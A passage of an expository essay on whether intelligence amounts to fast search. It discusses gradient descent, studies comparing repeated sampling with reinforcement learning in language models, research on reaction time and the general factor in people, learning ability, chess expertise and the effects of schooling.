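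"Blind" is also hard to define. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute over Campbell's theory had lasted half a century partly because neither side defined the word. He describes each idea by how likely the thinker is to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and what the thinker already knew about its usefulness. The householder who picks the right key because he knows it fits is at the sighted end of the scale, and a visitor who picks the same key by luck is at the blind end. Most expert guesses would fall between the two. Learning moves a thinker towards the sighted end, so less selection is needed.

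### Computing a direction instead of guessing

The way most modern AI systems learn is a harder case for Campbell's claim. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, and its designers usually train it by gradient descent. For each batch of training examples, this method calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error. It then changes all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

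Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope of the error is −6. If the procedure repeatedly moves w by a quarter of the slope in the opposite direction, w becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, halving its distance from 3 each time. The slope determines the direction of each move, so the procedure never tries values such as 40 or −7 and rejects them.

The advantage grows with the number of weights. If a network had a million weights and its error were shaped like a perfectly round bowl in a million dimensions, the slope would point straight at the bottom, and one step of the right length would get there. A random direction would nearly always be almost at right angles to the best one. Even moving the ideal distance along it would remove on average only a millionth of the remaining error, so after a million such moves about 37% would be left. Real networks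 don't have such tidy errors, so one step is never enough, but the example shows how much more information a slope can contain than a verdict of "better" or "worse".

Computer scientists often call gradient descent a kind of search, because it moves through possible settings of the weights to find a good one. Designers also use ordinary trial and error, testing different networks and step sizes and keeping what works. Turing expected child machines to be developed by trial and error too. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, but added that the experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations", because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it.

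Tracing a cause is different from trying out variants, and gradient descent uses calculation to do something like tracing. Both could count as search in a broad sense, but neither fits Campbell's description of blind variation very well, because both use information about whether a change will help before making it. Campbell's defenders can say that mathematicians discovered gradient descent by trial and error, which would place the blind variation in the history of mathematics rather than in the machine.

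### When each attempt changes the next

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance of success after n guesses, assumes that every guess is equally likely to be right and faces the same test. Learning violates both assumptions. Gabora (2013) makes this point about Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next, so she argues that the sketches can't be treated as rival candidates from which he selected the fittest.

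A defender of the search view could describe Picasso as searching with a checker that changes as he goes. That seems fair, but it makes the value of speed much harder to predict. A thousand artists who drew one sketch each could not build on one another's work, just as the thousand Einsteins working separately could not. A faster Picasso would gain more from his extra attempts than a faster P-type machine gains from its failures, because he learns from each one.

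### If everything is search

The search view can avoid these difficulties by using a broader definition of search. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* counts any variation, "whether guided by foreknowledge or not", as trial and error if something eliminates the bad variants and keeps the good ones. Gradient descent might fit this definition, and so might following instructions, if the pupil would have dropped an instruction that didn't work.

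*Universal Selection Theory* considers whether such a theory is true merely by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" is. It argues that a theory can be stated both as a tautology and as a claim that evidence could refute, and it offers Campbell's bolder claim as an example of the second. This is a reasonable defence of Campbell, but the bolder claim is hard to reconcile with instruction and gradient descent. The broader version avoids this problem because it drops the claim that the variation is blind.

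The broader version also no longer supports the conclusion that faster search means more intelligence. If learning a card game is a search for a program that plays it well, that search is different from looking for the best card to play in a particular hand. The ready-made player only searches for a card, so if it ran a thousand times faster, it would choose its cards sooner but still never learn a second game.

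## Repeated guessing and further training in language models

Developers can get more right answers out of a language model by letting the unchanged model try each question many times, as a speed-up would allow, or by training it further so that it does better at the first attempt. If extra attempts always gave the same results as training, that would be good evidence for the strong search view.

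A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Each answer is a guess whose chance of being right depends on what the model has learned. Researchers measure the effect of repeated guessing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single attempt.

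Researchers usually estimate pass@k by collecting more than k answers. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets it right twice. Of the 252 possible sets of five answers, 56 contain only wrong ones, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems language models could solve by guessing repeatedly. One test, SWE-bench Lite, consists of problems that users had reported in real software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt, and 56% at least once when it had 250 attempts at each. The best system then available fixed 43% with a single attempt.

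The tests on maths and competitive programming allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. With the same 1 in 5,000 chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. Its chances must therefore have varied greatly, from a few problems it could solve in some thousands of attempts to many more it had almost no chance of solving.

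Brown and colleagues found that, for most models and tasks, the share of problems solved after k attempts roughly follows exp(ak^b), where a and b are fitted to the results. If Gemma's results continued along such a curve, a further thousandfold increase, to ten million attempts per problem, would raise the share it solves from 7.1% to about a third, a large gain from speed alone.

Repeated guessing raised the score of Pythia-160M, the second smallest of the eight Pythia models, from 0.27% to 57% on maths problems. But none of the eight solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training had included less computer code than that of the other models. If so, repeated guessing helped these models only in the subject they had learned something about.

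More attempts could sometimes make up for a weaker model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts at each problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the problems, whereas one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. As in the board games, how well this worked depended on the task. Given the same amount of computation, a Llama model with 8 billion weights solved more maths problems than one with 70 billion because it could make more attempts, but the larger model was almost always better at competitive programming.

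### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

These results count a problem as solved if any of the answers is right, but that helps only people who can identify the right answer. Programmers can run tests, and Lean can check a formal proof. For ordinary maths problems, Brown and colleagues used the answer key, which a person with a new problem doesn't have.

They also tried selecting answers without the answer key. One method picks the most common answer, another uses a second model to score the answers, and a third combines the two. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MATH, a set of maths problems.

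| | 100 answers per problem | 10,000 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| At least one answer is right | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Largest gain by any selection method | 40.5% | 41.4% |

Without the answer key, making a hundred times as many guesses therefore raised the model's score by less than one percentage point. Voting picks the most common answer, so if a model finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts and makes the same mistake two hundred times, the mistake wins however many attempts the model makes.

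When the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to school-level problems, they judged it correct in 96 cases. Few of these answers, then, were lucky guesses, and a better checker would have had sound reasoning to detect.

Even the automatic checkers made mistakes. For 11.3% of the software problems, running the tests again on the same solution could give a different result. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct, often because they accepted only one of several valid outputs. Guessing repeatedly at such a problem is partly a search for whatever the tests happen to accept.

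### Does training do more than guessing?

In all these experiments, the models learned nothing from their earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from them. The model tries each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Turing's P-type machine learned from the same kind of signal, but it kept or cancelled entries in a table, whereas this training also changes how the model answers other questions.

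Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only helps it find in fewer attempts what it could already find in many. They compared models before and after this training on maths, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If the training adds abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both have hundreds of attempts.

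It usually didn't. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 olympiad-level maths problems that it hadn't trained on. The "base model" is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Version | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

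Further training nearly tripled the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 256 attempts. Other models showed the same pattern. With 128 attempts on a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than the version given further training.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

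Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers word for word. On the two problems they checked, these answers were as probable as the base model's own most typical ones. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on an easier test. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all of them. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability even before training. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but finds that longer training also improved the reasoning modestly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*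 (2026) concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

These findings support the view that intelligence is fast search. Training that raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 50% per attempt reduces the average time to a solution as much as making the model fifty times faster.

But repeated guessing and further training are equivalent only when something can check the answers. A base model may produce one right answer in a hundred attempts and have no way to identify it, whereas the trained model is right half the time on its first attempt. Training has built part of the checker into the generator, as in Newell and Simon's algebra solver. So even if reinforcement learning adds no abilities in Yue and colleagues' sense, it can be worth more than a speed-up.

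### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. This is a risk in AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they had another language model judge the reasoning several times. The base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be correct, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more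 convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

They also explained how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. The reward favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But training also reinforces mistakes that happen to give the right answer. In their own training run, nearly all the final answers to easy questions eventually became right, but a substantial share of them still came from flawed reasoning.

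Yue and colleagues had already checked whether lucky guesses explained their results. They removed twelve AIME problems that looked easy to guess and found much the same pattern in the other eighteen. They also read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 out of 25, and the trained model to 23 out of 25. In programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test, the base model caught up with the trained model as it had in maths.

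Wen and colleagues compared only one base model with one trained model, and the judge could make mistakes. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of maths problems, and it disappeared on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. The reply shows that pass@k can overstate a base model's ability in maths, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

### Why training can lose abilities

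Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but deny that this shows the model has gained no new abilities. If a model solves a training problem once in eight tries, its chance of success is probably near 1/8, and at that rate the chance of 256 straight failures is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on this problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model repeat its most common solutions and stop producing rarer ones.

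In one of their experiments, most of this later training had little benefit. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the score with one attempt on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that training can worsen performance on problems the base model solves only rarely. It recommends preserving the base model's original probabilities on those problems.

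Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. On difficult tests, the trained model scored higher than the base model when both had 256 attempts at each problem. They also found that ordinary training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though the trained model failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

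Some of those gains may have been luck. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve the problem. The result of the experiment with the failed problems is harder to attribute to luck, because the score rose for the whole test.

### Learning what guessing didn't find

Reinforcement learning works poorly on problems that a model never solves. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, training makes attempts like those two more likely and attempts like the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

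Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way round this. They based new puzzles on *Manufactoria*, a computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, and used a programming language they had invented themselves. They tested a small model called Qwen3-4B, which couldn't have seen the language before. It failed all 128 attempts at every one of the 100 test puzzles, and training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't improve its results.

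The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Like the clicking dials on the combination lock, this signaled when the model was getting closer. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, but by then the model was solving an occasional puzzle, so the researchers could switch to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose sharply, and by the end it was solving nearly all of them.

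At 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps took about 350,000 attempts. This was a long search, but afterwards the model could solve new puzzles of the same kind. The base model would have had to start a new search for each one.

The result isn't conclusive, because 128 attempts at each puzzle is few by the standards of Brown and colleagues. If the base model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it could easily have failed all 12,800 attempts, but it would have had a 63% chance of solving a given puzzle within 10,000 attempts. The failure of the first training method suggests that the true chance was lower than 1 in 10,000, but only a much longer test could show how much lower.

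In a related study, models trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls coped with harder versions of the task and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, but they did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. According to Sun and colleagues, an earlier long training run called ProRL had also produced gains on puzzles that its base model did badly on. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL's developers acknowledged a loss on the pass@k measure.

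### Teachers and component skills

A teacher's solutions can supply what a model's own attempts lack. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones at the limit of its ability. They then showed it a teacher's worked solutions to twenty of these and used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. They did this three times. Across five models, the average score for 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

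Yue and colleagues had found something similar. After a small model learned from many solutions written by a stronger one, it beat its base version at every number of attempts. Both results support Turing's remark that rewards and punishments are only part of teaching.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine simpler abilities into new ones. Suppose a problem takes four skills, and a model applies each correctly 5% of the time. If the skills are independent, the model will solve the problem about once in 160,000 attempts. If practice on simpler problems raises each skill to 90%, it will solve the full problem about 66% of the time. A researcher who gave the original model 256 attempts would almost certainly have called this a new ability, even though the model could already apply each skill occasionally.

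On the wider dispute, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a model may have all the ingredients of a solution yet never produce a complete one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) provides some evidence for this. One version of a small Llama model, which learned directly from worked examples of combined problems, solved 10.5% of the problems in the hardest test of generalisation. Another version, which learned the component skills first and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning, solved 36.9%.

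But reinforcement learning can select a better method only if the model already has one. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained some models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, some backwards and some by either method. Reinforcement learning then taught the third group which method suited which problem. The models trained in only one method stopped improving on longer problems at about 60% and 50%, because they had no better method to choose.

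A model's earlier training can even determine which side of the dispute its results support. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score for 32 attempts when it started from a model that had only learned to predict text. It slightly lowered the score when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. The paper's tentative explanation is that the worked solutions had left little to discover.

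The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that about two-thirds of the maths and programming studies it cites mainly emphasised better results from a single attempt, while about a third reported better results from many attempts. These counts show that neither result is isolated, but they can't settle the dispute because researchers choose what to measure.

### When an ability counts as new

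The disagreement is partly about what counts as already having an ability. A language model typically gives every possible text some probability, however small, and Brown and colleagues note that any such model would eventually solve every problem given unlimited attempts. By that standard, training could never add an ability, but a machine that types letters at random would also have every ability.

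Yue and colleagues avoid this by asking what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on computing speed. An ability that is new when the base model has 256 attempts may not be new when it has a million. A defender of the search view can fairly say that some of today's new abilities will stop counting as new as computers get faster.

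The evidence still suggests that search and learning play different roles. When a model already succeeds sometimes, ordinary reinforcement learning has mostly achieved what the model could have achieved with more attempts and a perfect checker. Where the model's own attempts hadn't succeeded, researchers made progress by adding partial credit, a teacher or practice on component skills. All three improve the guesses themselves, and running the base model faster would not have produced those improvements.

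### Puzzles built to resist guessing

It's hard to tell how much of a model's performance on ordinary maths or programming tests comes from its training data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to reduce this problem. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so practising one shouldn't help much with the next. According to Aguilera Briones, people solve the puzzles easily, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set.

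A computer could try to solve such puzzles by pure search. It might have a hundred basic operations, such as rotating a grid or filling in a shape, and try every sequence of them until one reproduced all the examples. There are 100 million sequences of four operations, which is manageable, but 10 million billion sequences of eight. Making the computer a thousand times faster would extend the search by only one and a half operations. Reproducing the examples is also a weak test, because a sequence can fit two or three examples and still be the wrong rule.

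A language model can generate more promising candidates. Brown and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt used repeated sampling on ARC puzzles in 2024 and found log-linear gains, with each tenfold increase in samples adding about the same amount to the score. This supports the weak search view, since the same model did better just by guessing more. But each extra guess helped less on average as the number grew, and the guesses came from a model that had already learned a great deal.

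## Mental speed and intelligence in people

Psychologists have long tested people with puzzles similar to Chollet's. In Raven's matrices, each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker must work out the rule and choose the pattern that completes the grid. People who do well on these puzzles also tend to do well on vocabulary, arithmetic and almost all other mental tests. Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904, and psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor of intelligence, or g.

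Psychologists calculate g, the general factor of intelligence, from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means people's results on one measure predict their results on another exactly, and a correlation of 0 means they don't help predict them. A negative correlation means high results on one tend to go with low results on the other. Since g only summarises these correlations, it doesn't explain why someone who is good at one test is usually good at the rest.

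### The theory that intelligent brains are faster

One explanation, which the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen championed, is that some brains process information faster than others. *Binet's Error* describes the reasoning. From the 1970s, researchers gave people tasks so easy that anyone could do them perfectly, and found that people with higher IQs finished them sooner. The researchers supposed that everyone runs essentially the same mental program, but some people have faster processors. A faster processor would help with every kind of task, which would explain why the scores rise together.

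On this theory, a very intelligent person differs from an average one in speed, as Aaronson's fast copy of Einstein differs from Einstein, though by much less. Jensen (2006) adds in *Clocking the Mind* that a general factor calculated only from timed tasks is closely related to ordinary g. He also argues that time is a better measure than a test score because it has a true zero. A response in 300 milliseconds takes half as long as one in 600, but a person with an IQ of 140 can't be said to be twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

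### What reaction times predict

Researchers measure simple reaction time by asking people to press a button as soon as a signal appears. To measure choice reaction time, they use several possible signals, each with its own button. Inspection time is how long someone must see a figure to identify it correctly.

Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review covered 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports that the review found correlations with g ranging from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight signals. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores take less time. Inspection time gives similar results. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* found a correlation of −0.34 between inspection time and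 scores on Raven's matrices.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so these reaction times account for between 5% and 16% of the variation in g. Of two people picked at random, the one with the faster simple reactions would have the higher g about 57% of the time, and the one who was faster on the eight-signal task would have the higher g about 63% of the time.

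Der and Deary found stronger correlations in 2,196 people from in and around Glasgow, whom they chose to represent the population at three ages.

| Age | Simple reaction time | Choice among four signals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

When Der and Deary combined the three age groups, the correlation for the four-signal task strengthened to −0.58, because older people are slower and score lower on the intelligence test. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link. Unreliable measurement makes the link look weaker. People's simple reaction times on two occasions correlate at only 0.67, and correcting for this and for errors in the intelligence test would raise the first figure in the table from 0.27 to about 0.34.

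Part of the link between mental speed and intelligence may come from time limits on the tests. Der and Deary's participants had ten minutes for 65 questions, so faster thinkers could reach more of them. But *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports that mental speed also correlates substantially with scores on reasoning tests that have no time limit, so time limits can't explain the whole link.

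The correlations don't show that speed makes people intelligent. *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2009) mentions the objection that reaction times may depend on how well people stay alert and ignore distractions. Someone who concentrates well would then react sooner and also score higher on intelligence tests, without having a faster brain. General health could also affect both. Jensen reports that reaction time predicts lifespan better than IQ does, which he takes as evidence that reaction time reflects something deeply biological. His finding would also make sense if good health helped people to react quickly, reason well and live longer.

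The differences in speed between people are also very small compared with the speed-ups in the thought experiments. At age 30, the average response in Der and Deary's four-signal task took 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 72. Someone one standard deviation faster than average was about 15% faster, and on average got about four more of the 65 questions right. Even if speed caused all of that difference, we couldn't infer from it what a thousandfold speed-up would do.

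### Making people faster

A better test of the theory is to make people faster and see whether their scores rise. Training seems not to raise them. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, point out that people who train their processing speed don't improve on measures they haven't practised. But practice may speed up only the practised skill, not the brain as a whole.

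In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues instead gave 47 participants nicotine, absorbed through the skin. Each participant was tested with both nicotine and a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, participants held a short list in memory and decided as quickly as possible whether a new item belonged to it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and made an electrical response in the brain called the P3 come sooner, but it had no statistically significant effect on their intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues concluded that greater speed doesn't cause greater intelligence, and suggested that some structural feature of the brain may affect both.

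This is the most direct evidence against the speed theory, but it is weaker than the paper's title implies. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract about the experiment, reports effects of 0.08 on reaction time, 0.12 on the brain response and 0.05 on test scores, all on a standard scale. If nicotine made no difference to test scores, chance would produce a result at least as large as 0.05 about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so this result doesn't establish an effect on test scores, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

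The speed theory itself might predict only a small effect. Suppose nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and a −0.3 correlation came entirely from speed raising scores. Test scores would then rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. An experiment with 47 people would probably not detect a gain that small.

Nicotine may also do more than speed people up. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* reports an experiment by Niemegeers and colleagues in which nicotine helped the people who had performed worst on a placebo and impaired those who had performed best. If nicotine made some people faster but harmed their reasoning in another way, the two effects could cancel out.

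### Taking longer over hard problems

Schirner and colleagues studied how long people spend on problems that need thought, using data on 1,176 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had taken two simple speed tests and a test of 24 pattern puzzles, which ran from easy to hard and had no time limit.

People with higher g did better on the speed tests, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. But on the puzzles, they typically took longer to reach a correct answer, with a correlation of 0.5 between g and time. Part of this correlation was inevitable because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reached more of the hard puzzles. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles and more slowly on the other sixteen.

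Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference on the hard puzzles. The comparison included only correct answers, and people chose their answers from a list, so some of the fast correct answers probably came from people who guessed without solving the puzzle.

The results still count against the idea that intelligent people simply finish everything sooner. The speed tests suggest that high scorers took less time over each step of their thinking, and these results don't show otherwise. High scorers may have considered more possible rules before choosing one, or persisted where others gave up. Either would fit the weak search view, but they got the extra search by spending more time.

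A puzzle from *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* shows why thinking faster doesn't always help. The player has to trace a path that collects every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, always moving to the nearest gem works, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead. Thinking faster wouldn't help a player who always moves to the nearest gem in those puzzles, because she would still reach the dead end, only sooner.

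Schirner and colleagues also simulated the brains of 650 participants. In the simulations, closer synchrony between brain regions made decision circuits gather evidence for longer, so their decisions were slower and more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that this is one of perhaps infinitely many mechanisms that could explain the data. In real brains, the average strength of the connections between regions correlated at only 0.13 with the time people took on the puzzles, and practically not at all with g.

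### Learning ability and test scores

If intelligence is the capacity to learn, people who score high on intelligence tests should gain more from practice. The psychologist Woodrow, whose description of intelligence anticipated Chollet's, reported an experiment in which 56 people practised seven tasks for 39 days and also took intelligence tests (Woodrow, 1938). Kaufman and colleagues report that this study and his 1946 study were among several early ones that found little or no relation between learning and general ability.

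That is a problem for the learning view, but gains from practice are hard to compare. Woodrow himself warned that the same gain in points may be a much greater improvement at one level than at another. A typist who goes from 20 words a minute to 40 gains more speed than one who goes from 80 to 90, but she hasn't necessarily learned more.

Kaufman and colleagues suspected that the early learning tasks had also been too easy. They used a harder one, in which people learn ten words that each have three partners. For example, if the word on the screen is LAB, pressing A brings up PUN, pressing B brings up TRY and pressing C brings up EGG. The learner sees all thirty combinations, takes a test with corrections, and then repeats the whole procedure three times. On average, participants got about 3 of the 30 right in the first test and 19 in the fourth.

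An earlier paper, *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between how fast people learned such combinations and their scores on Raven's matrices. Learning ordinary pairs of words didn't correlate significantly with these scores, which supports the suspicion about easy tasks. Inspection time and several other processing tasks also predicted Raven scores, but the fast learners weren't noticeably better at them, so learning and speed seemed to contribute separately.

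Kaufman and colleagues tested this with 169 students aged 16 to 18. They calculated g from tests of pattern reasoning, verbal reasoning and mental rotation. They also measured learning, processing speed and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Learning, speed and working memory each helped to predict g independently of the other two. The correlations between g and single rounds of learning ranged from 0.19 to 0.34, so learning did not predict g much better than reaction time does in other studies.

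All the students attended one selective college in Cambridge, so the correlations may be smaller than they would be in the general population. The researchers published a one-page corrigendum in 2010. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, Tamez, Myerson and Hale studied a wider range of ages, from 30 to 80. Their data fitted a model in which working memory affects learning, which in turn affects the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

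These findings are good evidence that g is more than speed. They also suggest that speed is relevant, since it still predicted g when learning was taken into account. However, like the reaction-time studies, they leave the direction of cause uncertain. *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* (2025) reverses the prediction, using ability on unfamiliar problems to predict how well people learn new words. That ability was a fairly strong predictor, whereas existing knowledge was not a significant one.

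Learning and reasoning might also help each other grow. A child who reasons well may learn more from her lessons, and what she learns may give her more to reason with. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese primary-school children three times and concluded that the two abilities do reinforce each other. This would fit the mutualism theory, on which test scores correlate because abilities help one another develop. If that theory is right, there may be no single quantity behind g, whether speed or anything else. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a reply based on simulated reanalyses, disputes that the children's results support Ren and colleagues' conclusion.

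### Recognition and search in chess players

Laboratory learning tasks last an hour or two, whereas chess masters have spent years learning. William Chase and Herbert Simon, building on work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, studied what masters gain from those years. They briefly showed players a chess position and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. Masters remembered realistic positions much better than weaker players did, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage therefore came from familiar patterns, not from better general memory. If a familiar pattern also brings a good move to mind, a master starts with better candidate moves than a beginner, however fast either thinks.

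*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examines how much chess skill depends on such fast recognition. It uses results from blitz tournaments, in which each game lasts about five minutes and players have little time to look ahead. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings (a correlation of 0.9). So the best players in ordinary games are mostly also the best when they have less than 5% of the usual time.

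Search may contribute more than the other 19%. If every player were 300 points weaker in blitz, the correlation would still be perfect, and the results wouldn't reveal the loss, because everyone in a blitz tournament is short of time. Strong players may also search faster than weak ones, which would help them in blitz too. Burns himself calls search "undoubtedly important".

Simultaneous play gives a better idea of how much lost time weakens a player, because only one side is short of time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examined games in which Garry Kasparov played about six other grandmasters at once. His rating in these games was only slightly lower than usual, which the paper takes as evidence for recognition. The drop of about 100 points isn't negligible for a world champion, since it would give him an expected score of 36% against himself at full strength.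 But if he had a sixth of the usual time for each move, he lost only about 40 points each time his thinking time halved. The program Fruit gained nearly three times as much from each doubling.

Other research suggests that people also learn to search further. Van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that players plan more moves ahead as they gain expertise in a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board. The game is simple to learn, but it has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

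*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) argues that people judge an unfamiliar game by quickly imagining how play might go, with little looking ahead. The paper compares them with a model of an expert, based on people who had played four-in-a-row for hours. The expert model looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. Practice may therefore improve a player's judgement as well as the depth of her search.

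Better judgement could explain why experts see further ahead. Suppose a player has time to consider 64 sequences of moves. If four moves look worth considering at every step, she can look three steps ahead, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If experience lets her narrow the four to two, she can look six steps ahead in the same time. To see that far without the experience, she would have to think 64 times as fast.

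## Education, culture and organisation

The four-in-a-row players improved by playing, but people acquire much of what they know at school. People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, perhaps only because children who already score well tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 142 estimates of the effect of schooling on test scores, from studies of more than 600,000 people. Each study used one of three methods to separate this effect from the tendency of higher scorers to stay in school.

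### What a year of schooling adds

In the first method, researchers test children at about twelve and again as adults, then check whether those who stayed in education longer did better than their first score predicted. Each additional year was associated with an average gain of 1.2 IQ points.

The early test can mislead, though. Suppose two girls both score 110, but one of them had a bad day and would normally score 115. She is more likely to go to university and to score well at forty, even if university doesn't improve her reasoning. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for unreliable tests.

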